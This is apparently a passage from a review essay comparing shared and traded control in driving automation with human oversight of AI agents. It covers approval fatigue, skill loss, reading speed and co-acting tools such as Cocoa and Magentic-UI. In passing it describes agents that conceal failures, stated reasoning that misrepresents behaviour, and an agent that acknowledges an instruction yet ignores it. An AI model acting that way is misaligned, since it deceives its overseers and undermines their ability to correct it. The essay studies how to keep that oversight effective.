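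The adversarial fault in the experiment was a false swerve on a clear road, so its frequency has no fixed relation to the number of emergencies. A better measure is the number of false swerves per 100 emergencies that the automation handles correctly. At the experiment's rates, shared control causes fewer crashes than traded control only if this number exceeds about 36 with weak guidance, or 38 with strong guidance.

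Because emergencies are rare, a system that swerves for no reason once in many thousands of kilometres could still do so more often than it saves anyone. De Winter's conclusion therefore holds for a system that almost never swerves without cause, and we cannot tell from the experiment whether a real system would meet that condition. His calculation also weighs a collision with a deer the same as a head-on crash.

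Another result of the experiment supports de Winter. Drivers in the traded group pressed the button to take back control about as quickly as the others, although the researchers had expected them to be slower after being out of the loop. But they had been out of the loop for only about three seconds, so the result is little evidence of how quickly someone would take back control after reading for half an hour.

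The two Michigan experiments suggest that a short time budget can count against either model. A driver with one second cannot reliably take over from a machine that fails, as Abbink argues, but also cannot tell whether a sudden swerve is a mistake, which supports de Winter's position. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose guidance that is stiff when the automation is confident and soft when it is not. This would work only if the automation were usually less confident when it was wrong. A system that wrongly detected a pedestrian with high confidence would steer hard into the other lane.

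### Sharing the takeover itself

Control can also pass back to the driver gradually. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, a master's thesis at Delft, tested this on 30 drivers in a simulator. Each driver took over from a self-driving car in two trials, each with ten takeovers at two levels of urgency. In one trial the driver got control back all at once, and in the other the automation kept applying forces to the wheel while it handed over authority. The debate paper lists this simulator study as one of its two side-by-side comparisons.

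The published version, by van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *SAE Level-3 Automation*, reports that haptic shared control improved safety and driver performance. At Level 3, drivers may do something else but must take over when asked. The article adds that the guidance needs to adapt to the urgency of the situation and the driver's intentions. Drivers change lanes in different ways, and two lane changes that take about the same time can involve completely different steering, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. The researchers therefore proposed planning the car's path from how drivers steer, which could reduce conflicts between the driver and the guidance.

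The result favours sharing, but only for the seconds in which control is transferred. Before that, the driver was out of the loop, as in any traded system. Abbink and Petermeijer supervised the thesis and co-wrote the article, so a replication by another laboratory would be useful. With ten takeovers in one trial, drivers could also predict them far more easily than on a real motorway.

### From the simulator to the road

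Petermeijer and other researchers, including Abbink and de Winter, compared traded control and haptic shared control in a real car on a test track, using the same steering algorithm for both. De Winter and colleagues described the study in 2022 as a manuscript in preparation. When passing a parked car, the algorithm steered uncomfortably close to it. With traded control, drivers took over and had to steer alone. With haptic shared control, they could steer further away but felt the wheel push back. Petermeijer expects both kinds of control to be annoying, though the drivers preferred shared control.

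The preference fits Abbink's argument that small corrections should not end the automation's help. But it concerns one kind of disagreement, in which the driver is clearly right and has time to respond. It doesn't show which arrangement leads to fewer crashes.

More recent work has not settled this either. Mueller and colleagues asked owners of cars with partial automation what they would want to do in various traffic situations. Owners of systems that stay on while the driver steers were more willing to steer within the lane than owners of systems that switch off, and more likely to want their hands on the wheel when a large vehicle was in the next lane. Systems that stay on may keep drivers involved, or people who like to steer may choose cars that have them. The answers are also stated preferences, which are weaker evidence than behaviour on the road.

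Roozendaal notes in *Design and real-world evaluation of three types of haptic lane-keeping support systems* that researchers often test lane-keeping systems in simulators, which leaves it unclear how their findings carry over to real driving. In both Michigan experiments, the simulator did not move, so drivers could not feel the swerve, and the car kept a constant speed, so they could not brake. They also knew that a collision would not hurt them.

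The sessions were also short. Each run in *Who's the Boss?* lasted about 90 seconds, for a total of less than 20 minutes of driving per person across all conditions. Experiments this short cannot fill the gap in the evidence on overreliance and skill loss.

Rare faults are especially hard to study. If automation fails in 1% of emergencies, 16 drivers facing eight emergencies each would see about one fault in total. Researchers therefore either make faults common, as in *Who's the Boss?*, where the automation missed one obstacle in five, or add a single fault at the end. Common faults keep drivers alert, however. In a 2018 experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, drivers whose automation had always worked braked later in a takeover than drivers whose automation had worked half the time. A driver who has gone years without a fault might brake later still, with or without hands on the wheel.

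## What blending needs from a task, and what AI agents' tasks provide

The steering experiments are useful for AI agents only where the two situations are alike. Someone watching a coding agent gets bored and loses track of things, just like a driver with idle hands, so the findings about attention may carry over. The findings about blending may not, because two parties can push on a steering wheel together but cannot combine their inputs that way on a command to delete a file.

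### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who oversee agents gradually lose the abilities that oversight requires. They apply Bainbridge's point about plant operators to people who use agents. They say somebody has to check an agent while it runs, because developers build agents for tasks that nobody has spelled out step by step and so cannot list every failure beforehand. Checking the finished output also misses some errors. The checker is usually the user, who also wants the job done.

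From there the argument has five steps, which rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Step | Evidence cited by Mitchell and colleagues | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agents ask for approval so often, and produce so much to read, that people stop paying close attention | Posts by Anthropic and others on approval fatigue, and accounts by individual users | Agents, but largely company posts and personal reports |
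| People fall back on shortcuts | Two studies of software developers from 2026 | Agents |
| They lose track of the situation and cannot step in well | Endsley and Kiris's 1995 work on the out-of-the-loop problem, and a 2013 study of people supervising several unmanned vehicles | Mostly older automation research |
| Their skills fade | Studies of doctors performing colonoscopies and of people writing essays with a chatbot | Other AI tools |
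| Careless approvals become training data, so agents learn to produce whatever tired people accept | Research on chatbots that flatter their users and on agents that conceal failures | Conjecture, with evidence for some of its parts |

The second step has the most direct support. In one of the two developer studies, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Passi co-wrote that study, so it is not independent of the argument. The other is a workshop paper, and Mitchell and colleagues describe this kind of evidence as early.

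We learn the least about agents from the fourth step. In a colonoscopy, the doctor guides the instrument throughout while software marks possible growths on a screen, so the software is a decision aid. If doctors lose skill even then, as the observational study suggests, staying involved in a task may protect skills less than Abbink hopes. These studies also compare people who use AI with people who do not, or the same people before and after they started using it, so they cannot separate the effect of checking a machine's work from the effect of letting the machine do it. Someone who handed over the same work and never checked it might lose as much skill or more. The paper's slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", therefore overstates the evidence. It would be safer to say that delegating work erodes skills and that overseeing the work may not be enough to prevent this.

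Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. This difference makes the user's job harder, but people can get better at hard jobs. The paper's other evidence against adaptation is personal accounts and the essay study, which measured brain activity and did not involve agents.

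Fatigue and skill loss also need different remedies. A tired reviewer recovers with a break or a shorter shift, while a reviewer who no longer knows the work needs to practise it without the agent, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. The paper recommends both. It also suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans. This would help because real faults are too rare to keep reviewers alert or to show whether they still are. The paper acknowledges the risk that employers could use the results to judge their staff.

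### The blending formula

When software blends two inputs, it usually takes a weighted average. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, set out the general approach, which is often written like this:

action = α × human input + (1 − α) × machine input

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the person's share of the authority. (Some papers attach it to the machine's input instead.) If a driver turns the wheel to 10 degrees, the controller's input is 2 degrees and α is 0.5, the tyres are steered to 6 degrees. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) also sets α to 0.5, so the operator's joypad and the robot's software contribute equally to the robot's movement.

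Choosing α is called arbitration, and *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) describes it as usually the hard part. One approach gives the robot more authority as it gets closer to the goal, or as its best guess at what the person wants becomes more probable. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) points out that the robot may then help with the wrong goal. It proposes checking how well the best guess explains the person's actions, and raising α if even that guess explains them badly.

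*BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot while it learns, gives the person more control when their movement differs from the robot's plan, when the robot is uncertain, or when the person pushes hard. It changes α gradually so that the person has time to react. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) lists systems that set the weight by the time left before a collision or by the driver's state. Dragan and Srinivasa's user study suggests that no single rule suits every case, because the best arbitration depends on the situation, the user, and the robot's confidence in itself and in the user.

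The formula does not apply directly to an ordinary steering wheel, as Marcano and colleagues note, because the driver and the motor act through torques that simply add up:

total torque = driver's torque + motor's torque + self-aligning torque

The self-aligning torque is the pull of the tyres. But a weighted average reappears if the driver and the motor both behave like springs. Suppose the driver's arms pull the wheel towards the angle θ_d with stiffness k_d, and the motor pulls it towards θ_m with stiffness k_m. If we ignore the tyres, the wheel settles at the angle θ where the two pulls cancel:

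k_d(θ_d − θ) + k_m(θ_m − θ) = 0

θ = (k_d θ_d + k_m θ_m) / (k_d + k_m)

This is the blending formula with α = k_d / (k_d + k_m). If the motor is as stiff as the driver's arms, each has half the authority. If the motor is three times as stiff, the driver's share falls to a quarter. When software does the blending, the program sets α, but here drivers can raise it by tensing their arms.

### When the average is worse than either input

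Blending can fail even in driving. If an obstacle is in the middle of the lane and the driver steers left around it while the controller steers right, each path is safe, but with equal authority the car drives straight into the obstacle. *Role Negotiation in a Haptic Shared Control Framework* (2016) concludes that simply adding the two commands in this situation is most likely dangerous, even though both the driver and the controller have seen the obstacle.

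Changing the weight α does not help much. Suppose each party wants to move the car 1.5 metres to its own side, and the car has to move at least 1.2 metres to clear the obstacle. The car then ends up 1.5 × (2α − 1) metres to the driver's side, where a negative number means the controller's side. It clears the obstacle only if α is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, so one party has to steer almost alone. This is close to switching control, which Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* as a special case of blending in which one party gets all the authority.

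Through a mechanical steering wheel, the driver and the controller can each detect when the other is steering differently, and one can give way. But this takes time, which drivers in the one-second emergency experiment did not have.

Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, attributes the failure to the weighted average's hidden assumption that each party has only one planned course of action. He proposes software that tracks several possible paths for the person and several for the machine, then looks for a combination that suits both. If the driver goes left, the controller can switch from its plan to go right to its second-best path on the left.

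The simpler fix of ignoring any human input that looks unsafe can also fail, as one of Trautman's examples shows. An operator hears an announcement that a lift is arriving and steers a robot towards the crowd in front of the doors, knowing that the crowd is about to clear. The safeguard overrides the operator, and the robot gets stuck at the edge of the crowd. Trautman's cases are thought experiments, and his method depends on a good model of what the person might do. But *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes linear blending as one of the most widely used methods and notes that it still tends to fail in cluttered scenes.

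Robots can also give the person more control where averaging is dangerous. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021), this happens at decision points, such as when there are several ways around an obstacle. In effect, the person and the robot share control along the route and trade it at decision points, and most of the actions that matter for the oversight of AI agents are decision points.

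### Five conditions, tested on three agent actions

The weighted average and the sum of torques both rely on features of steering that other tasks may lack.

1. **The action is a quantity, and values in between are acceptable.** Nobody can multiply a command by 0.5 unless it is a number. Cubuktepe and colleagues give the example of a person whose command is "up" and a machine whose command is "right", which do not combine into a third command. They blend probabilities instead, so the robot might go up half the time and right half the time.
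2. **Both inputs arrive on a similar time scale.** The formula combines what both parties want at one moment. Trautman describes a remote operator who sees a passage closing and tells the robot to go right, but the instruction arrives late. The software gives the old instruction little weight and heads for the passage.
3. **Both parties can perceive the state they are changing.** They do not need the same view. Marcano and colleagues point out that two people carrying an object see different things if one of them walks backwards. But each has to notice when the joint movement goes wrong.
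4. **Each effect is small, and the next input can correct it.** A badly chosen α moves a car only slightly before the driver pushes back. BlenDAgger's gradual changes in authority help for the same reason, because little happens before the person has responded.
5. **The person attends to one machine.** The formula needs a human input at every step. If the person is looking elsewhere, the machine is acting alone, whatever value the program has given to α.

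The table applies these conditions to three things that an agent might do.

| Condition | Editing a paragraph | Deleting a file | Sending a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity with acceptable values in between | No, except for features such as length | No | The amount is a quantity, but values in between are usually wrong |
| Similar time scale | Possible if the agent works in small steps | No, the deletion is almost instant | No, the order is almost instant |
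| State that both can perceive | Yes, both can see the text | Partly, since the file's importance may not be visible | Partly, since an invoice may not be genuine |
| Small, correctable effects | Yes, until somebody sends or publishes the text | Only if there is a backup | Rarely, once the money has left |
| One person per machine | Depends on how the person works | Depends on how the person works | Depends on how the person works |

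Editing a paragraph is the agent task most like steering. A person and an agent can work on the same paragraph, but they cannot blend their inputs if the person writes that a project is late and the agent writes that it is on schedule, because no sentence lies halfway between those claims.

Deleting a file fails the first condition completely. If the person wants to keep the file and the agent wants to delete it, blending probabilities would delete it half the time. Random choices make sense for a robot that takes many small steps, since going up half the time and right half the time produces a roughly diagonal path. With a single deletion, they would only leave the outcome to chance.

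An action can be a quantity, like the payment, and still be unsuitable for blending. If the agent reads an invoice as €1,200 and the person remembers €800, paying €1,000 is wrong whichever of them is right. If they disagree about whom to pay, there is nothing to average. Mitchell and colleagues list deleted files and unauthorised transactions among the risks of agents, so the comparison with steering is weakest for the actions that most need oversight.

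Whether an effect can be corrected depends on both the action and its surroundings. Deleting a file is harmless in a folder that keeps old versions but may be disastrous in a live database without a backup. Designers can often change the surroundings, but they cannot make deletion something that happens by degrees.

Agents are easier to oversee than cars in one respect. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second while its driver works out what to do, but an agent can usually stop before a payment and wait until the next morning. The delay is rarely dangerous, so an agent's designer, unlike a car's, can often set the time budget. By Petermeijer's rule, a long time budget favours traded control, provided the agent stops before the harmful step. There are exceptions, such as an agent defending a network during an attack.

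### Reading speed and agent speed

A driver can see where the car is in its lane at a glance. Someone overseeing an agent has to read. A simple illustration shows how quickly this becomes a problem. The numbers are assumptions, not measurements:

- An agent takes six actions per minute, one every ten seconds.
- Each action leaves 100 words to read, including the command and its result.
- The person reads 240 words per minute, so one action takes 25 seconds.

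| | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 6 | 30 |
| Reading time needed for each minute of the run | 2.5 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Share of actions that the person can read | 40% | 8% |
| Reading left over after ten minutes | 15 minutes | 115 minutes |
| Actions per minute for each agent if every action needs approval | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Even a single agent acts faster than a person can read its proposed actions. If it waits for approval of each one, an action takes 35 seconds instead of 10, because the person needs 25 seconds to read it. With five agents, the person reads without a break and each agent gets one approval about every two minutes, which removes much of the benefit of running five.

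The result depends on the assumptions. If the person needs only five seconds per action, one agent takes up half of their time, but five agents still produce two and a half times as much as they can read. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for tests to finish would be much easier to follow. But the illustration leaves out time for thinking, checking anything outside the record and switching between agents, so it probably understates the work.

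The person could also read only the actions that matter. With the original numbers, someone overseeing five agents can keep up if no more than 8% of the actions need reading. Whether this is safe depends on how well a person or program picks out those actions.

A person who keeps up with an agent on average can still be too late to stop a particular action. Someone who reads every action after it has happened would learn about a deletion 25 seconds too late. Agents work so fast that they produce more than one person can read, and there can be almost no time to stop a single irreversible action. Hiring more reviewers would help only with the volume.

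### What designers can keep from shared control

Designers of AI agents can still use several ideas from shared control without the weighted average.

A person can make small corrections without ending the automation's help, as Abbink argued for haptic steering. For example, a person could change one line of an agent's draft and have the agent continue from the corrected version. It is less clear how often the person should make corrections. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing its changes, so that related changes are easier to judge together. But a mistake at the start of a large batch affects everything built on it, so smaller batches make sense where redoing the work would take a long time.

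Drivers using haptic guidance feel the machine's action itself, whereas an agent's plan in words can misdescribe what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that found models' stated reasoning does not always reflect what drove their behaviour. An interface that shows intentions should therefore also show the actual tool call, including the exact file, recipient or amount. The harness can display this without relying on the model's description.

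Authority can also vary by degree across actions, rather than within a single action. Abbink and colleagues describe rigid and soft "virtual fixtures", which push an operator's hand away from forbidden areas. For an agent, a rigid fixture would be a harness that refuses to run a command, and a soft one would be a request for approval. An agent might read files freely, edit them in one folder, ask before deleting anything and have no access to the bank account. One party still controls each action, so this is a graded form of traded control.

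Deciding when the agent should ask is harder. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a self-driving system's candidate paths differ from each other and change from one moment to the next. If they vary too much, the system asks the driver for help. A harness could do something similar by having the model produce several plans and asking the person when the plans conflict. This would miss mistakes the model makes in every plan, so a payment should need approval even when all the plans agree.

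Drafts and staged changes can restore the fourth condition, that effects be small and correctable. A harness can move files to a bin instead of deleting them, or schedule a payment for the next day with an option to cancel. This gives the person a day or more to notice a mistake, instead of less than a second. But somebody still has to review the changes, and after ten minutes the single agent in the illustration has produced 25 minutes of reading, whether its changes are live or staged. Staging may reduce the load somewhat if the person reviews only the net result, because edits that the agent later reversed no longer appear.

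People and machines can also blend their plans instead of their movements. Nguyen and colleagues argue that averaging two paths destroys the intention behind each, so their system translates the paths into descriptions such as "turn left" or "slow down". A model that processes images and text then infers what the driver is trying to do and chooses the driver's plan, the machine's plan or a combination. In one example, the driver steers left around an open car door as oncoming traffic approaches, and the system combines the two plans into a safer manoeuvre.

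Participants in a survey agreed with the system's decisions in 92% of cases. But the researchers selected the 40 simulated scenarios themselves and wrote the human plans to be either correct or incorrect, and the participants were not driving. The system also caused fewer collisions than the automation alone, but this result came from a different mode, in which it requests human input when it is uncertain. In the blending mode, the model makes the final choice, so drivers have less authority than they would with a steering wheel they can overpower.

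AI agents may suit this kind of blending better than cars do, because they can wait. Suppose an agent plans to delete duplicate files to save space, while the person wants to keep everything until an audit is over. A combined plan could compress the duplicates now and delete them after the audit, which serves both purposes without averaging the two plans. The agent can then show the person the plan and wait for them to accept it before acting, so the person keeps the final decision even if a model combined the plans.

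## Experiments in which a person and an AI agent work at the same time

Several research groups have built interfaces that let a person keep working on a task while an AI agent runs, instead of taking turns with it by approving its plans. These co-acting designs, in which both change the same work while it is in progress, are the closest AI agents come to continuous shared control. The studies are small, with between 7 and 30 people in each, and they provide more evidence about how people liked the arrangement than about how many of the agent's mistakes they caught.

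### Dividing a plan between a researcher and an agent

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a document editor for scientists that contains an AI agent. The researcher highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent suggests several plans for answering it. The researcher picks one, and it appears in the document as a list of steps, such as finding papers on a topic or summarising what they have in common. Each step has a switch that assigns it to the agent or to the researcher. The researcher can also rewrite, add or delete steps, and if an edit makes the rest of the plan incoherent, the agent writes new steps to follow it.

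The plan runs like a computational notebook, in which data scientists execute a program one block at a time. The researcher can run a single step and check the result before starting the next, or let the agent work through the whole plan. The agent waits when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher. The output of each step opens in a side panel, where the researcher can edit it. For example, if a search misses an important paper, the researcher can add it to the list, and later steps use the corrected list.

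Sixteen researchers in computer science and related fields, 14 of them doctoral students, tried Cocoa in a lab study. Each brought two unfinished tasks from their own project and did one with Cocoa and the other with a chat window beside the same editor. Both systems used the same language model and search tools. The table shows how participants spent their time in sessions of about 25 minutes.

| Activity | Cocoa | Chat window |
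|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's output | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| Planning with the agent, or prompting it for new output | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Editing outputs and doing their own steps, or prompting the agent to change its output | 15.2% | 3.1% |

The differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. People who could change the agent's work directly did so, and spent less time just reading it. Participants completed 86 steps in total. They made 28 edits to steps, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted four. The designers conclude that participants accepted most steps as the agent proposed them. That is true of the wording and the assignment taken separately, but edits and reassignments total 43, so if no step received both, only half of the steps were unchanged.

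A high acceptance rate could mean that the plans were good or that participants didn't look at them very hard. We cannot tell which, because nobody independently judged the plans. Participants rated Cocoa as easier to steer than the chat window (a median of 4 against 3 on a five-point scale) and about as easy to use. Their ratings of how useful the results were did not differ significantly. We do not know whether using Cocoa improved their research.

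In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, even steps that Cocoa had assigned to the participants by default. Some were curious about what the agent could do, and one said they had no time to do the steps themselves. Seven participants then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week and kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions, close reading and writing arguments. One often kept the last step, which concerned the project's main innovation, and did not trust the agent with something nobody had done before. A short lab session may therefore understate how much work people want to keep, though the seven were volunteers and probably liked Cocoa more than the others did.

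### Sharing or fast trading

In Cocoa, the user and the agent both edit the plan, so they share control of it, but they mostly take turns controlling the work. Every step has one owner, and the agent stops when it reaches a step that belongs to the person. The survey of 22 agent systems by Feng and colleagues, three of whom also helped design Cocoa, lists taking over a step in Cocoa as a transfer of control, alongside taking over the browser in Operator.

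A person and an agent do sometimes work at the same time. One participant let the agent continue while they checked its earlier outputs, reasoning that this got the next step started and that they could always go back and correct something. But the participant and the agent were working on different steps.

Trading control quickly may still avoid part of the out-of-the-loop problem. A researcher who has just corrected a list of papers knows exactly what the agent will work from next, whereas a driver who has been reading for half an hour while the car drives itself does not know what the car is responding to. Several participants ran the plan one step at a time because an early mistake would spoil everything after it. Those who ran the whole plan at once gave up the chance to check what each step would work from.

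### Working on the same canvas

Graphic design is better suited to shared control, because a designer can see what an agent is doing without reading about it. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) put an agent into Figma, a design program, where it worked in visible steps, such as drawing a rectangle. One of the ten professional designers who tried it said there was no need to read a paragraph, because seeing the agent create a button was enough to know what was happening. This is close to how a driver sees the car's position in its lane.

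The agent could not see the designers' work as clearly. It compared the canvas before and after each round of operations but did not separate its own changes from theirs, so it sometimes misread or undid their work. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent was running, much as some drivers switch off lane-keeping assistance that annoys them.

The researchers then built a second agent, Cleo, that tracks who made each change. It gives priority to the designer's edits and revises its plan only if an edit conflicts with the plan or suggests a new direction. Twelve other designers used Cleo for two tasks lasting 30 and 40 minutes, and the next day explained their actions while watching recordings of themselves. They made 255 requests, and the table shows what they did while Cleo was carrying out those requests. The figures add up to more than 100% because designers often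 did several of these things during one request.

| What the designer did | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70.2% |
| Ignored the agent and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked directly on the design alongside the agent | 33.7% |
| Gave the agent spoken guidance or a new task | 26.7% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.1% |

The third row is an upper limit on shared control because it covers five activities. In the one closest to sharing, the designer and agent edited the same element at the same time. The designer divided up the work in three others by copying a half-finished element for use elsewhere, duplicating the agent's work and developing the copy separately, or finishing a part that the agent had not reached yet. In the fifth, the designer changed one element to show the agent what to do with the rest, which is an instruction given by example.

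Designers worked alongside the agent when they had nothing else to do. When they were busy with their own part of the design, they gave spoken guidance, ignored the agent, or noticed a problem but found it too much trouble to correct. Designers who did not yet know what the agent could do tended to let it finish without stepping in, even when they saw a reason to. Shared control therefore depended on the designer being free, attentive and familiar with the agent, which fits the earlier condition that the person attends to one machine.

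People and AI agents can work in the same document without sharing control. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) describes a study in which 30 people in 14 teams used agents in a shared text editor for a week. The agents' responses appeared as comments, so the agents acted as decision aids. The teams fitted the agents into their existing habits of authorship and control and did not treat them as team members.

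### Taking the browser from the agent and giving it back

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines several of these ideas for agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. The person and the agent first edit a plan together, and the agent starts only when the person accepts it. While the agent runs, the person watches its browser in a window and can take control at any time, for instance to pick a different seat on a shuttle bus, and then hand control back. The agent can also interrupt to ask for help or for approval of an action that may be hard to undo.

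The researchers tested this on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require skills such as web searching and calculation. They used a second language model in place of a person. This simulated user was either a stronger model than the agent's or the same model with a human-written solution plan for each task.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
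|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | None possible |
| Agent with a stronger model as the user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Agent with a better-informed model as the user | 51.9% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues regard these gains as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since a real person could step in at any moment and not only when asked. But the figures could also be too high, partly because a simulated user never gets bored or forgets to reply. The written plans also often contained the answer. The researchers tuned the simulated user's instructions to stop it giving the answer away, but it still did so in 6% of tasks in which the agent gave a final answer. If the agent gave none, the simulated user answered instead, which happened in 18% of tasks in the last row. In the extreme case, where all of these answers were right and the agent alone would have failed all of those tasks, 18 of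 the 21.6 percentage points gained would come from the simulated user supplying answers, not from overseeing the agent.

The agent asked for help much less often than it needed it. Even with the better-informed user, it failed 48.1% of tasks, but it asked for help in only 10% of tasks and left the final answer to the user in 18%. So in at least a fifth of tasks, it gave a wrong answer without having asked for help while working. Its instructions told it to try everything else before asking. Mozannar and colleagues chose that wording through informal testing, and admit that they had no objective way to determine when an interruption is justified.

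Twelve real people then used Magentic-UI for an hour and ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out the cheapest tickets for an aquarium. Some caught mistakes, such as an agent looking up prices for a Monday when the user had asked for a weekend. But people also let mistakes pass after noticing them. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and thought this was probably good enough. Another realised that the aquarium prices did not come from the official website and decided to trust them anyway.

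Participants gave Magentic-UI a usability score of 74.58 out of 100, although only five of the twelve wanted to use it frequently. The researchers gave examples of mistakes but did not count how many people caught or missed, and the usability score does not measure whether Magentic-UI makes people better at oversight. To find out, researchers could plant errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and compare how many people correct when they can join in with how many they correct when they can only review the result.

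### Coding assistants and coding agents

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer writes and has a chat window, with OpenHands, an autonomous agent that does the whole job. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot but had never used OpenHands spent 40 minutes with each tool, on similar tasks. The tasks included fixing bugs in real software and writing programs to collect and analyse data from the web. Some of the researchers worked at All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands.

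| | GitHub Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Average user effort on correctly solved tasks | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Average total time on correctly solved tasks | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The difference in correct solutions is large and statistically significant, and it favours handing over the work. The comparison of effort is less reliable. Of the 20 participants, 25% is only five people, so the Copilot average is based on very few cases. The researchers also measured effort differently for the two tools. For Copilot they counted the whole session. For OpenHands they counted only the time between the agent's last action and its first action after the user's next message, which left out the time people spent watching the agent work.

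The total times in the last row suggest a problem for shared control. A developer who follows the agent from start to finish takes about as long as one working with Copilot, so the agent saves time only if the developer does something else while it runs. OpenHands still produces more correct solutions, but a person who also wants to save time has to accept some of the out-of-the-loop problem.

The experiment is a weak test of inline suggestions, because Copilot users mostly pasted the task into the chat window. Participants' opinions were more mixed than the results. Just over half said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though this preference was not statistically significant. Participants also tended to want to keep using Copilot. Some disliked how much OpenHands did without being asked, and one complained about getting ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. The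 students were new to coding agents, so experienced users might find the agents' output easier to understand.

People are also poor judges of how much time they save when they work interactively with AI. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarises an experiment by other researchers in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects. The developers estimated that the coding tool Cursor had made them 20% more productive, but tasks took them 19% longer with it. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code. The experiment used a less capable agent than those available now and did not compare interactive use with full delegation. But it shows that a study that only asks people whether a tool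 made them faster can report a speedup when the tool slowed them down.

### Points of control

Most coding agents can either run without interruption or ask about everything. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this choice between full autonomy and constant supervision a "false dichotomy". They argue that a single autonomy setting cannot suit developers for a whole task, because developers sometimes want to set a broad goal and sometimes want to make a precise change. They think an agent should instead recognise when it could take different paths or has to commit to one, and offer the person a choice at those points. The agent handles the details alone in between, so it and the person trade control rather than share it.

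They also propose a way to measure whether an agent is steerable. The agent's run is a series of actions divided into segments, each with a point of control. Suppose that the person makes an intervention *u* at one of these points. Let *τ′* be the run that follows, and *τ\** the run that would follow if the agent did exactly what the person intended. Then

steerability = average similarity of *τ′* and *τ\** over all interventions

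If a person tells a coding agent to leave the existing database alone and the agent changes only other files, the two runs are similar and the score is high. If the agent acknowledges the instruction but rebuilds the database anyway, the score is low. A second measure compares the agent's points of control with those an expert would have chosen.

The first measure shows whether an agent obeys, which matters for oversight, but not whether the person was right to intervene. An agent that carries out a mistaken correction exactly gets a perfect score. Someone also has to work out the ideal run for each intervention, which takes a lot of work for long tasks. Wang and colleagues make an argument but report no experiment showing that people catch more errors this way.

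The bigger difficulty is finding the right points. If the agent picks them, it has to recognise its own doubtful decisions, and the agent in Magentic-UI often did not. Abbink made the same objection to traded control in cars. Designers can avoid some of the problem by fixing the points in advance, as Cocoa does by letting the person stop after any step. According to the Cocoa paper, a plan written in advance also lets people spot risky steps, such as those that involve passwords, and keep them for themselves. But a plan covers only the risks someone foresees, and an agent may run into a new one in the middle of a step.

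Better models would reduce the need for some interventions. In Son and colleagues' study, designers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task in 10.6% of requests, and because the quality of its work had dropped in 15.3%. They also stepped in for reasons unrelated to mistakes, such as wanting to use a result early (14.5%) or to refine details themselves (9.8%), and these reasons would remain even if the agent never made a mistake. Taste and convenience are good reasons to build co-acting tools, but they do not show that people need to work alongside an agent to oversee it.

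### What joining in costs

Even small suggestions take time to check. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of code completion in which programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying suggestions. Cocoa's designers cite an experiment in which people considerably improved an agent's performance by taking part while it carried out its plan, but doing so took a lot of mental effort. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. A researcher might be willing to check every paper in a list for a grant application, but not for a quick look at a new topic.

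Interruptions are also a burden, although people object to some more than others. Several Magentic-UI users wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague, for example about their budget before it recommended restaurants. Two preferred to get several questions at once. Others were irritated when they asked for a change to the plan and then had to approve the changed plan. People seem to welcome an interruption when they have information the agent lacks, and to be annoyed by one when they have already given the answer.

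People who leave the agent to work in the background also have to catch up when they return. Some participants found this easy because the interface summarised what the agent had done, but one said it was hard to go back after missing something as it happened. Another thought that watching the whole time would defeat the purpose of using an agent. The participants ran three short tasks for less than an hour, and it would be harder to return to five tasks that had been running since the morning.

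### Influence on the person

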